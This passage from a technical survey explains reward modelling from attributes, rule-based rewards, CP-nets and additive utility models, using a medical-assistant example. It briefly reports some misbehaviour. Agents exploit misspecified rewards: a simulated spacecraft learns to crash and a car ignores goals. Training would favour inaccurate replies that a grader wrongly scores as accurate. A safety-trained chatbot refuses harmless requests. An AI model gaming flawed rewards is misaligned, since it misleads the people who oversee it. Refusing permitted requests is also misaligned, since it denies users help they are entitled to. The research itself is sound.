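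Much of the advantage also seems to come from the scoring model's earlier training. When Go and colleagues used only one attribute, overall helpfulness, the Flan-T5 version still won 70.7% of the time on the chat data. Choosing the reply with the highest score on a single attribute needs no weights, and so no human comparisons. The best six attributes raised the win rate to 75.4% and all 14 gave 74.2%, with standard errors of three to four points, so the comparisons added a few points at most.

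The fitted weights are also a poor guide to what people value. Readability's weight was 0.18 with scores from GPT-3.5 and −0.12 with scores from Flan-T5, although the human comparisons were the same. Most of the attributes overlap, so weight can shift from one to another without changing the regression's predictions much. Someone who inspects the weights to check whether the reward reflects clinicians' priorities could easily be misled.

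The models that did the scoring are long obsolete, and later methods have also changed the design. Some replace broad questions, such as whether a reply is helpful, with narrow ones that a model can answer more reliably. Others use a language model to propose the attributes, which Go and colleagues had suggested as a promising next step. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the reward model the text of the conversation along with structured features, so the features no longer have to be sufficient on their own, but a model that takes text as input has many more unknowns to estimate.

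### Rewards built from rules and trees

OpenAI used narrow questions to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse unsafe requests. Its researchers had noticed that annotators given vague instructions applied their own preferences. Some favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore broke the company's policy into yes/no questions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. Written rules determine which combinations of answers are ideal, less good or unacceptable for a given type of request.

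The reward is a weighted sum of 18 to 23 of these probabilities, added to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. To set the weights, a language model wrote four replies of differing quality to each of 6,700 prompts, the rules ranked them, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings, with no human comparisons of replies. About 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

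Mu and colleagues needed human labels only to tune the grader's instructions, and they labelled 518 replies for this. In the version they compared it with, annotators rated four replies to each of the 6,700 prompts, or about 27,000 in all. That is about fifty times as many replies, but the reduction in human judgements was only about three- or fourfold. Each of the 518 replies needed a yes/no label for every relevant statement, and there were 13 to 18 of these depending on the type of request, which makes roughly 7,600 judgements. Each one was quicker to make, since checking for an apology takes less time than rating a whole reply. The 7,600 excludes the comparisons used for the helpfulness model and the work of writing the policy.

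In a human evaluation, the rule-based chatbot avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of the harmless requests. The chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. The rule-based chatbot was therefore slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests, and whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the unsafe replies are. When the researchers cut the human ratings to 518 replies as well, the resulting chatbot did slightly worse on both measures than either full version, though they call this only a rough comparison because different people did the labelling.

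For systems that act in a simulated world, the attributes are often direct measurements, such as position and speed, so nobody has to score them. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned from comparisons which measurements matter. Their reward is a tree of yes/no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. Situations with the same test results get the same reward, so sufficiency holds if the tests separate situations that should get different rewards. The algorithm starts with a single reward for every situation, adds the tests that best explain the comparisons, and then removes those that contribute too little. Most of the finished trees had 7 to 14 distinct rewards.

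Each experiment used 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time. This is far more than the number of rewards in the tree, partly because the comparisons were also used to decide where to put the tests. The method came close to ordinary training on all four tasks when a known reward function supplied the answers. It succeeded on two tasks and failed on the other two when 62 people supplied the answers for a fixed set of recordings.

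One failure involved a simulated car that had to drive to a goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The learned reward penalised leaving a narrow corridor, and the car often ignored goals that lay elsewhere. More comparisons of the same recordings would probably not have helped, because driving straight and reaching the goal nearly always occurred together in them. Bewley and Lecue could at least find the error by reading the tree, which is much harder with a neural network.

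An attribute was also missing in a task that required landing a spacecraft gently. With one person giving feedback during training, the first tree rewarded being close to the ground whatever the speed, and the craft learned to crash. In a second run, the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over a longer stretch of training, so the person saw more of the later behaviour. The new tree penalised descending too fast. A developer can therefore repair an omission without more judgements, as long as the attribute is available and some of the comparisons show its effect.

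### Where the attributes come from

Experts usually write the list, as they did for the 13 questions and for OpenAI's rules. This takes no comparisons, but the experts may leave out something that they take for granted. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model find the attributes instead. The input is a collection of options with no human judgements attached, and the procedure has five stages:

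1. Draw 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for five reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair, which gives 1,000 reasons in all.
3. Have the model merge the reasons into themes and condense those into 10 or 15 named attributes, with a description of the low and high ends of each.
4. Have the model judge which of two options has more of each attribute, in both orders, and discard inconsistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the remaining verdicts into scores.
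5. Find a direction for each attribute in an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents a text. New options then get their scores from the embedding without further questions to the model.

The researchers tested the attributes on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, from which a model estimated ten weights for that person. This model predicted held-out choices better than one using ten random directions in the same embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named attributes also predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most.

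Twenty choices are still few for estimating ten weights. In simulations with artificial people whose preferences depended only on the ten attributes, the model predicted 59% of choices correctly for dilemmas and 65% for films, compared with 50% for guessing. The artificial people chose with some randomness, so even perfect weights would not have predicted every choice.

Some participants also saw three of the model's conclusions after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could correct them. Letting people accept or remove the conclusions raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no detectable effect for films. Letting them choose a level on a five-step scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. These gains required up to 60 extra answers per person and depend on how heavily the model weighs the corrections. At the settings used during the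 experiment, they were between 0.1 and 1.8 points. People who could accept or remove conclusions about their film tastes preferred the corrected summaries even though accuracy hadn't improved, so approval of a list of attributes is weak evidence that it predicts a person's choices.

For chatbot replies, Wojtowicz and colleagues produced a list of 15 attributes from 50 replies but did not test it on people. The list includes conciseness, clarity, practicality and even sustainability, but not accuracy, probably because they instructed the model to avoid general judgements of quality and look for things that people value differently. That makes sense for predicting individual tastes, but a reward for a medical assistant most needs the attributes that everyone values. A developer who used this list unchanged would give the assistant no direct incentive to be accurate. The closest attribute to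 a frightening tone is emotional resonance, on which comforting and alarming replies might well get similar scores.

Attributes can also come from an existing reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model describe how replies with high and low rewards differ, then adds or removes the described feature to see whether the reward changes. This can find attributes that nobody thought to list, but because they are the ones that affect the old reward, they may include its mistakes. A later section covers rubrics that a language model derives from a few judged pairs. In each case, it seems sensible to let experts cut and extend the model's list before anyone estimates weights.

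### How many attributes, and who scores them

Including an unnecessary attribute usually does less harm than omitting a necessary one. Adding "frightening tone" as a fifth medical attribute raises the minimum number of error-free answers per context from 13 to 21, but leaving it out causes errors that no number of answers can correct. Still, every attribute needs its own scores, and overlapping attributes make the weights hard to interpret. Go and colleagues saw no gain beyond six attributes, though all of theirs were broad attributes that a general-purpose chatbot needs. A developer could start with a long list and drop attributes whose removal doesn't change the predictions.

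People can score the attributes of only a small sample of replies, because training involves far more than anyone could read. A model has to score the rest, and its accuracy depends heavily on its size. OpenAI's largest grader judged 93.6% of the yes/no statements correctly, the next two sizes 74.8% and 68.1%, and the smallest 43.8%. If errors on different attributes are independent, a grader with 93.6% accuracy gets all four medical attributes right for 77% of replies, while one with 74.8% accuracy does so for only 31%.

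Human comparisons can reveal that a score is unreliable, and the fit then gives it a smaller weight, but they don't correct such errors. A reply that the grader wrongly scores as accurate still gets the same credit as one that is accurate. Training also makes these replies more likely. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and $\beta = 1$, an inaccurate reply that the grader scores as accurate becomes about seven times as likely, relative to an otherwise identical one that it scores as inaccurate. Narrower questions help, since Mu and colleagues found that language models answer specific questions more accurately than broad ones. For example, a grader can probably tell whether a reply mentions death in its first sentence more reliably than whether it is frightening. But the narrow question misses other ways of frightening people, so the list of questions has to grow.

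The developer therefore needs human labels to check the grader, and these can outnumber the comparisons that determine the weights. Labelling 100 replies on four attributes takes 400 yes/no answers and estimates a grader accuracy of 94% on each attribute to within about five points. Ranking the 16 kinds of reply by a weighted sum takes at least about 66 comparisons per context when a quarter of the answers are wrong. Only the 100 labels for whether a reply is accurate require a clinician, because anyone can see whether it is short, states its uncertainty or urges a visit to the doctor.

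## Eliciting conditional preference statements

A weighted sum gives each attribute a single weight, so stating uncertainty either always raises a reply's score or always lowers it. Clinicians may well want the effect to depend on whether the answer is right, since admitting doubt makes a wrong answer less dangerous but a right answer less clear. People can often state such a preference directly as a conditional rule, and each rule settles many comparisons.

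In *CP-nets* (2011, first published in 2004), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues set out the standard way to collect such rules. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who was choosing a table with his wife and said that a round table is better than a square one. He meant this only for tables of similar height, wood and price. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

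### When one statement covers many pairs

A ceteris paribus statement saves judgements only if it holds whatever the other things are. Preferential independence is the name for this property. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two values of an attribute $X$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be any two settings of all the other attributes. $X$ is preferentially independent of the others if

$$x_1y_1 \succeq x_2y_1 \iff x_1y_2 \succeq x_2y_2$$

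where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Whichever value is better against one background is then better against every background. Conditional preferential independence requires the same thing only while certain attributes $Z$ keep a given value $z$:

$$x_1y_1z \succeq x_2y_1z \iff x_1y_2z \succeq x_2y_2z$$

Preferential independence need not be mutual. An accurate reply is better than an inaccurate one whether or not it states its uncertainty, but whether stating uncertainty is better depends on whether the reply is accurate. The definition also covers only which option is preferred, not how strongly. Accuracy could matter ten times as much in an emergency as in a routine case and still be preferentially independent of the context.

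Boutilier and colleagues ask two things about each attribute: which other attributes could change the person's mind about its better value, and which value is better in each of those cases. The answers form a CP-net (short for conditional preference network), a graph in which an arrow runs to each attribute from every attribute that affects it. The attributes at the start of the arrows are its parents, and each attribute has a table with one statement for every combination of its parents' values. A clinician might give these answers for the medical assistant:

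| Attribute | Depends on | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Nothing | Accurate is better |
| Urges seeing a doctor | Context | Better in an emergency, worse in a routine case |
| Short | Context | Better in an emergency, worse in a routine case |
| States uncertainty | Accuracy | Better if the reply is inaccurate, worse if it is accurate |

The context is a parent without its own table because the assistant can't choose whether it faces an emergency. The clinician has made seven statements and answered four questions about what depends on what, for a total of eleven judgements.

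Her statement about accuracy determines which reply she prefers in 16 pairs, one for each of the eight settings of the other three attributes in each of the two contexts. Each of the other six statements does the same for eight pairs. Together, the seven statements cover all 64 pairs of replies to the same question that differ in exactly one attribute.

Chains of such single changes order further pairs. Take just accuracy and uncertainty, which the clinician covered in three statements. If a reply is accurate, leaving out the uncertainty is better. If it states its uncertainty, being accurate is better than being inaccurate. If it is inaccurate, stating the uncertainty is better than leaving it out. These three steps put all four combinations in order:

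| Rank | Reply | Preferences it goes against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate, no uncertainty stated | None |
| 2 | Accurate, uncertainty stated | Uncertainty |
| 3 | Inaccurate, uncertainty stated | Accuracy |
| 4 | Inaccurate, no uncertainty stated | Both |

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013), a republished 1999 conference paper that introduced these networks, gives an example of the same form. The paper calls the complete order somewhat surprising, because going against the parent's preference turns out to be worse than going against the child's even though nobody has asked which attribute matters more. If the clinician had said that stating uncertainty is always better, her two statements would have left one pair unordered: an accurate reply that states no uncertainty and an inaccurate reply that does. The conditional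 preference orders more pairs because it adds a step to the chain.

### Where the saving comes from

In an emergency, the clinician's statements imply that a short reply is better than a long one if both are accurate or both are inaccurate. They don't determine whether an accurate, long reply is better than an inaccurate, short one, even with the other attributes equal, because no chain of improvements leads from either reply to the other. A clinician who puts accuracy above everything could agree with all seven statements, and so could one who thinks that a frightened person will read only one line, but the two would disagree about which of these replies is better.

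In each context, the statements order 74 of the 120 pairs (32 directly and 42 through chains) and leave 46 undecided in this way. The number of rankings still possible is a better measure of what is missing. There were about 21 trillion per context before the clinician said anything, and 183,958 of them fit her statements. Telling those apart takes at least 18 more yes/no answers per context. A developer who needs the full order in both contexts should therefore expect to collect at least 47 answers (the original eleven plus 36) instead of 90. This is a good saving, but much smaller than comparing seven with 90 suggests.

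The rest of the saving comes from assuming independence. Only five of the seven statements apply in an emergency, and five yes/no answers to arbitrary comparisons might still leave about 650 billion possible rankings. The statements leave far fewer because each one also rules out every ranking in which an attribute outside the table makes a difference. If the clinician overlooked such an attribute, the statements rule out correct rankings.

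The seven statements determine the best kind of reply in each context, although they don't specify trade-offs. In an emergency, the best reply is accurate and short, urges seeing a doctor and states no uncertainty. In a routine case, it is also accurate and states no uncertainty, but it is long and doesn't urge a visit. Eleven judgements compare well with the 30 error-free answers it took to find the best kind by comparisons. The statements aren't enough for training on expected reward, which requires somebody to supply numerical trade-offs, for example in a UCP-network.

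The number of statements grows slowly as long as each attribute has few parents. Suppose there are ten yes/no attributes, each with at most two parents, and the arrows never form a loop. The attributes can then be listed so that parents always come before their children. The first attribute has no parents and needs one statement, the second has at most one parent and needs up to two, and each of the other eight needs up to four. The maximum is $1 + 2 + 8 \times 4 = 35$. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, prove the general formula for $n$ attributes with $m$ values each and at most $k$ parents:

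$$(n-k)\,m^k + \frac{m^k-1}{m-1}$$

For ten yes/no attributes, it gives these figures:

| Most parents per attribute | Most statements needed | Pairs settled by a statement with that many conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 512 |
| 1 | 19 | 256 |
| 2 | 35 | 128 |
| 3 | 63 | 64 |
| 5 | 191 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 1 |

An arbitrary ranking of the same 1,024 kinds of reply takes at least about 8,770 yes/no answers. As in the small example, this figure isn't directly comparable with the 35 statements, because they leave a great many pairs undecided.

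### Drawing conclusions from the statements

Finding the best reply takes one pass through the network. The pass starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its better value, and continues down the arrows. This also works if some attributes are already fixed. For example, if the assistant has to give a long reply in an emergency, the same pass finds the best long reply.

Testing whether one reply is certainly better than another (a dominance query) can be much harder, because it requires searching for a chain of improvements, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose we want to know whether, in an emergency, a short, accurate reply with a statement of uncertainty is better than a long, inaccurate one without it. If the search starts from the worse reply and makes it accurate first, it can't reach the better one, because adding a statement of uncertainty to an accurate reply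 isn't an improvement. If it adds the statement first, then makes the reply accurate and then shortens it, every step is an improvement, so the search succeeds.

Boutilier and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the shape of the network. The table combines their results for yes/no attributes with a general result that Alanazi and colleagues report.

| Task | Network | Computing time |
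|---|---|---|
| Find the best reply | No loops | Proportional to the number of attributes |
| Find an order for two replies that the statements allow | No loops | Proportional to the number of attributes |
| Test dominance | At most one parent per attribute, no loops | At most proportional to the square of the number of attributes |
| Test dominance | No loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored, few parents | Polynomial |
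| Test dominance | At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Test dominance | Any consistent network | PSPACE-complete |

Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still. This is a serious obstacle for an online shop that describes its products by a thousand attributes, but it hardly matters for a reward model with ten, because a computer can quickly list all 1,024 kinds of reply and the 5,120 single changes between them. The medical network is easy in any case, because no attribute in it has more than one parent.

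Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a seller who wants to show products in a sensible order can use any order that the statements allow. A developer could sort replies the same way and train on the result, but the sorting would have to rank the accurate, long reply either above or below the inaccurate, short one (second row of the table). The assistant would then learn a trade-off that no clinician had chosen.

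### When nobody knows what depends on what

The procedure assumes that the clinician can say which attributes affect her preferences. If she can't, the developer has to infer the arrows from her answers, and theorists have studied how many answers this takes.

Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, allow two kinds of question. One is a comparison of two replies. In the other, the learner presents its whole current network and asks for a case that the network gets wrong. In practice, the system can do this by acting on what it has learned and waiting for corrections. In their example, a household robot picks evening outfits for its owner, and if she changes one item before leaving, the robot has found an error. The assistant could similarly show a clinician its preferred reply and let her change one attribute.

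Corrections alone are provably not enough to learn a conditional preference network, because a person can keep giving valid corrections that rule out hardly any of the possible networks. Combining corrections with comparisons works well. When a correction contradicts an existing rule, the learner uses binary search to find an attribute whose value changed the preference. It takes one case in which the rule held and one in which it failed, builds a new case by changing half of the attributes on which they differ, and asks for a comparison there. Each answer halves the number of attributes that could be responsible.

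A network without loops then needs at most one correction for each statement and each arrow, plus $e\lceil \log_2 n\rceil$ comparisons, where $e$ is the number of arrows and $n$ the number of candidate attributes. The medical network has seven statements and three arrows. If the context is counted as a fifth attribute, the network needs at most ten corrections and nine comparisons, compared with eleven judgements when the clinician can name the dependencies herself. The largest network with ten attributes and at most two parents each needs at most 52 corrections and 68 comparisons. If those ten attributes were among 1,000 candidates, the maximum number of comparisons would rise only to 170.

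Alanazi and colleagues studied learning from comparisons alone, which suits a developer who can't count on people volunteering corrections. They show that with ten attributes and at most two parents each, there are at least 35 single-attribute pairs for which every combination of answers is possible, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 35 comparisons. If the arrows were known, then, a rule would convey no more than a well-chosen comparison. Asking for rules is still useful because people also say what the rules depend on. Alanazi and colleagues give algorithms that come close to the minimum number of comparisons, but argue that without corrections this number can't stay logarithmic when many attributes are irrelevant.

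Koriche and Zanuttini's guarantee also requires every answer to be correct. Binary search is especially fragile because one wrong answer can lead it to the wrong attribute. If people err a quarter of the time, a search of four questions gets four correct answers only 32% of the time. Alanazi and colleagues adapt their method for networks with at most one parent per attribute to tolerate some wrong or missing answers, but only under certain assumptions about the errors.

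Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, prove that extracting a network from an existing set of comparisons is intractable in general, even under several simplifying assumptions. Their algorithm finds a network that predicts new preferences accurately, but only if the comparisons meet certain conditions. Alanazi and colleagues explain that comparisons of options differing in a single attribute meet these conditions. Two replies sampled from a chatbot almost always differ in several attributes, so a developer will usually have to write pairs that differ in only one. Such pairs are also easier for people to compare. Koriche and Zanuttini cite consumer research which found that people can meaningfully compare options only if the options differ in very few attributes.

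### Checking independence with a few comparisons

The clinician said that short replies are better in an emergency, and this determined the preferred reply in eight pairs. But if the replies don't tell the person to see a doctor, the longer one may be better because it at least has room to describe the warning signs. Four of the eight preferences would then be wrong, and the clinician might not have noticed because she was picturing replies that do urge a visit.

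Two comparisons can reveal the problem. The developer shows her a short and a long reply that are both accurate, state their uncertainty and urge a visit, and then a short and a long reply that do none of these things. If only one of these attributes affects her preference about length, her answers will differ, because all three attributes change between the comparisons. Koriche and Zanuttini use this test in their algorithm for networks in which each attribute has at most one parent. Here she prefers the short reply in one comparison and the long one in the other. Any of the three attributes could be responsible, and the binary search needs at most two more questions to identify it as urging a visit. The table for length then needs a row for each combination of context and urging, which raises the total from seven statements to nine.

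The test can miss an attribute that matters only in combination with another. If long replies were better only when a reply is accurate but doesn't urge a visit, neither comparison would show it. To detect any dependence on up to two attributes, the backgrounds have to include all four combinations of values for every pair of attributes. Four backgrounds are enough for three attributes:

| Background | Accurate | States uncertainty | Urges a visit |
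|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For nine other attributes, six backgrounds suffice, although there are 512 in all.

Checking each of the seven statements against two backgrounds takes 14 comparisons and raises the total from 11 judgements to 25. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the two answers for a statement will disagree 37.5% of the time even when the preference doesn't depend on the background. Asking five clinicians and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 25% to about 10%, if their errors are independent, but raises the number of comparisons from 14 to 70. Asking each question once and repeating only those where the answers disagree takes fewer judgements, but it misses some real dependencies, because an error can make two answers agree when they should differ.

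### Contradictory statements

If a network has no loops and every statement makes one value strictly better than the other, the statements can't contradict each other. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by constructing a ranking that satisfies all the statements. They first sort the options by an attribute without parents, then sort those that share a value by the next attribute, using the statements that apply to them.

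When the arrows form a loop, the statements may or may not be consistent. Suppose a clinician says that stating uncertainty is better in a long reply and worse in a short one, and that long is better if the reply states its uncertainty and short is better if it doesn't. These statements are consistent and produce two equally defensible favourites, a long reply with uncertainty and a short one without. Now suppose a colleague reverses the table for length, preferring short replies with uncertainty and long ones without. Starting from a long reply without uncertainty, we can add uncertainty, shorten the reply, remove the uncertainty and lengthen the reply again. Each change is an improvement according to the statements, yet the last one returns us to the original reply, so no ranking can satisfy the statements and no reward can represent them.

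Statements can also conflict without any loop among the attributes. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) describes sets of statements whose conditions overlap. For the medical assistant, one clinician might say that an accurate reply shouldn't state uncertainty, and another that an accurate reply to a routine question should state it. Both statements apply to an accurate reply to a routine question about a cold, and they recommend opposite things. People often give a general rule and then an exception, which creates this kind of overlap. Filling in a table prevents these conflicts because each combination of conditions has exactly one row.

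Indifference can also cause contradictions, though less obviously, even in a network without loops. In the earlier example about doses, the developer didn't care whether the assistant used metric or imperial units but wanted both doses in the same units. The seemingly natural way to record this, as indifference about the first dose and a preference for the second that depends on the first, produces a contradiction. Metric twice is better than metric followed by imperial, which is as good as imperial twice. Imperial twice is better than imperial followed by metric, which is as good as metric twice, so metric twice would have to be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues show that such a network is unsatisfiable and recommend either making each choice depend on the other, which creates a loop, or treating the two choices as a single attribute.

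When there are only a few attributes, a computer can find all these contradictions. It draws an arrow from each reply to every reply that differs in one attribute and is at least as good, then looks for a cycle in which at least one step is an improvement. The developer can then show the clinicians the cycle and ask which step they would withdraw. Fitting a reward to ordinary comparisons averages over such conflicts, so the developer has no opportunity to ask.

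### Can attributes of good text be separated?

All of this assumes that each preference depends on only a few other attributes. In the preprint *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (March 2026), Cheng argues that for text, the best value of each attribute depends on all the others, so no finite set of rules or examples can specify which replies are better. For example, the right amount of detail depends on what the reader knows, which affects what counts as helpful, which in turn affects what counts as concise. Cheng recommends that developers collect prohibitions instead, and considers these finite in number, independent of each other and easy to check.

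Part of this objection concerns the strength of a preference more than its direction. How much brevity matters may well depend on the rest of the reply, but a conditional statement requires only that short remains better than long. "Accurate is better" probably holds however much the strength of that preference depends on the rest of the reply. This dependence becomes a problem again once the statements need numbers.

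Some couplings do reverse the direction of a preference. Conditional tables can represent these, but they need more statements to do so. If every attribute depended on three others instead of two, the maximum for ten attributes would rise from 35 statements to 63. If each could depend on all the attributes before it in the list, the maximum would be 1,023. If every attribute depended on all nine others, which would create loops, the tables would have 5,120 rows, one for each pair of replies that differ in a single attribute. Eliciting statements would then take as many judgements as asking about each of those pairs.

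Merging attributes can remove a loop. If detail and length affect each other, the developer can combine them into one attribute with four values, which a person can rank with at most five comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues report that they found it hard to think of natural preferences with loops, since a loop implies that all the attributes in it are equally important. However, their practical experience came from the layout of web pages and medical records. An X-ray and a page of notes are separate objects, so they are much easier to consider separately than detail and length are.

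Attributes with many values, such as length in words, are also difficult because they can require large tables. In *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012), Yaman and desJardins keep the tables small by giving such an attribute a single break point. In their example, an auctioneer wants payment by cheque up to \$50 and by credit card above that, so the table needs two rows instead of one for each of 1,000 prices. The same could work for a rule about what long replies should contain. But their method also requires that either less of the attribute is always better or more is always better, and the best length is often somewhere in the middle. A 40-word reply about chest pain may be better than either a 400-word reply or a four-word one.

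The condition "other things being equal" is also hard to meet in text. Adding a statement of uncertainty makes a reply longer, so keeping the length equal may require changing another sentence. Some combinations of attributes, such as a full explanation in five words, can't be written. A chain of improvements that passes through an impossible reply relies on a preference the clinician couldn't have formed by reading. It is safer to have someone write a few of the intermediate replies, and to merge two attributes if nobody manages to vary one without the other.

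Prohibitions don't avoid the problem either. "Never be inaccurate" needs no conditions, but it corresponds to the only unconditional statement of the seven. A rule against urging people to see a doctor would be dangerous in an emergency, and a rule against failing to urge them would annoy everyone with a cold. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to describe with prohibitions, and these are the attributes where the coupling is worst.

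Cheng's position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't establish how many parents a typical attribute of text has. A developer can estimate this for a particular assistant from the spot checks. If most statements pass, or need one more condition, the tables will stay short. If nearly every statement reverses against some background, Cheng's description fits that assistant, and the judgements would be better spent on ordinary comparisons.

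## Turning statements into a numerical reward

The clinician's statements rank the four combinations of accuracy and stated uncertainty, but training on expected reward also requires the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose an accurate reply is worth 5 points more than an inaccurate one when neither states any uncertainty. Suppose also that needless uncertainty lowers an accurate reply's reward by 1 point, and that admitting uncertainty raises an inaccurate reply's reward by 2. The four combinations are then worth 5, 4, 2 and 0 points. Rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 0 would fit her statements equally well, but an assistant trained on them would behave quite differently.

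To turn the statements into a reward, a developer therefore needs a number for the strength of each stated preference and an assumption about how those numbers combine.

### Numbers that a computer can supply

A computer can produce a reward from the statements alone. In *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie and Doyle (2002) draw an arrow from each option to every option that is worse according to some statement. They give four ways to compute scores from this graph. The first scores an option by the length of the longest path of arrows leading down from it, and the second by how many options can be reached by following arrows from it. The third uses the option's distance from the top. The fourth sorts the options into any order that fits the statements and scores them by rank.

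All four methods produce rewards consistent with the statements, but the rewards can otherwise differ. For example, one reply to an emergency might be accurate but long and not urge seeing a doctor, while another is short and urges a visit but is inaccurate. Neither states any uncertainty. The longest-path method gives the first reply 3 points and the second 2, while counting the options below each reply gives both 3. Sorting can put either one first, because the clinician's statements don't determine their order. In McGeachie and Doyle's own example, an option that no statement mentions gets the lowest possible score from the longest-path method and the highest from the method that measures from the top.

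The graph can also grow exponentially as attributes are added. A companion paper, *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002), splits the attributes into groups that don't affect each other's preferences, scores each group separately and adds up the scores. Each group has a scaling constant, which the computer chooses to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In an emergency, accuracy and uncertainty form one group, while urging a visit and brevity each form their own. Any positive constants will do, because the clinician hasn't compared one group against another. If she added that an accurate, long reply is better than an inaccurate, short one, this would rule out some constants but leave infinitely many others, so she has to supply the sizes herself.

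### When the sizes can be added

Adding up the sizes assumes that the attributes are additively independent. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, first presented in 1995, define attributes as additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries in which each attribute, taken by itself, has the same probabilities. The reward is then a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Suppose two assistants each give accurate replies half the time and state their uncertainty half the time, but one states its uncertainty exactly when it is wrong and the other exactly when it is right. The clinician isn't indifferent between them, since the first averages $(5+2)/2 = 3.5$ points and the second $(4+0)/2 = 2$.

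*Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 2013) reduces the test for two yes/no attributes to one equation. The value of having both attributes plus the value of having neither must equal the value of having only the first plus the value of having only the second. Here the two sides are 4 and 7, and the difference of 3 is the interaction between accuracy and uncertainty.

Attributes can fail the test even if the direction of every preference is constant. In Bacchus and Grove's example, being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1 and being neither 0. Health is always better than sickness and wealth always better than poverty, but having both is worth more than the sum of their separate values. Shoham (2013) points out in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* that changing the 5 to a 3 would make the attributes additively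 independent.

A generalized additive model relaxes the assumption by adding up terms for groups of attributes, which may overlap. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced it in 1967. It requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries only if every combination of values within each group has the same probability in both. For the medical assistant, the clinician's statements suggest

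$$u = u_1(\text{accuracy}, \text{uncertainty}) + u_2(\text{urging}, \text{context}) + u_3(\text{brevity}, \text{context})$$

Bacchus and Grove find the groups by testing pairs of attributes. They draw a line between two attributes if, with all the others fixed, the person cares how the two are correlated, as the clinician does with accuracy and uncertainty. Every set of attributes that are all connected to one another becomes a group, provided no other attribute is connected to all of them. In their paper on CP-nets, Boutilier and colleagues call full additive independence a very strong assumption and this conditional version more promising in practice.

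The table shows how many numbers remain to be specified for each form of reward once the unit and zero point are set. Bacchus and Grove note that listing a separate value for each of $N$ outcomes leaves $N-2$ free numbers. The medical example has 32 combinations of reply and context, but 29 free numbers rather than 30, because each context can have its own zero.

| Form of the reward | Medical example | Ten yes/no attributes |
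|---|---|---|
| Full table | 29 | 1,022 |
| Generalized additive | 6 | 34, if each attribute interacts only with the two before it |
| Additive | 3 | 9 |

The generalized form can represent the clinician's conditional preferences, which the purely additive form can't, and it needs only three more numbers. Its saving over valuing every combination separately is much greater in larger problems. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2005) uses 378 numbers to value rental cars with 26 attributes, which can combine in about 62 billion ways.

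### Numbers that agree with the statements

A generalized additive model can still assign rewards that contradict the clinician's statements. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013; first published in 2001) prevents this by putting the numbers into the tables of a CP-net. A reply's reward is the sum of one entry from each table, and the entries must agree with the conditional statements.

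The difficulty is that changing a parent attribute also changes which row of its children's tables applies. Suppose an accurate reply that states its uncertainty becomes inaccurate. It loses 5 points for accuracy but gains 3 for stating uncertainty, which scores $-1$ in an accurate reply and 2 in an inaccurate one. The accurate reply therefore still scores 2 points higher. If accuracy were worth only 2 points, the accurate reply would score $2 - 1 = 1$ and the inaccurate one 2, which would contradict the clinician's statement that accurate is better.

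In general, the gap for a parent must be at least as large as anything the change can recover through the children. Let $x_1$ be the better value of attribute $X$ and $x_2$ the worse one, and let $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ be the children of $X$. Each table entry is a number $f$, and the condition is

$$f_X(x_1) - f_X(x_2) \;\ge\; \sum_i \big[\, f_{Y_i}(y_i \mid x_2) - f_{Y_i}(y_i \mid x_1) \,\big]$$

for all values $y_i$ of the children and all values of any other parents. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the numbers agree with the conditional statements if and only if every attribute meets this condition. In the medical network only accuracy has to be checked, since context has no table of its own.

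Some care is necessary in reading the individual entries, because points can move from one table to another without changing any total:

| Reply | Total | Accuracy entry + uncertainty entry | The same total, split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no uncertainty stated | 5 | 5 + 0 | 4 + 1 |
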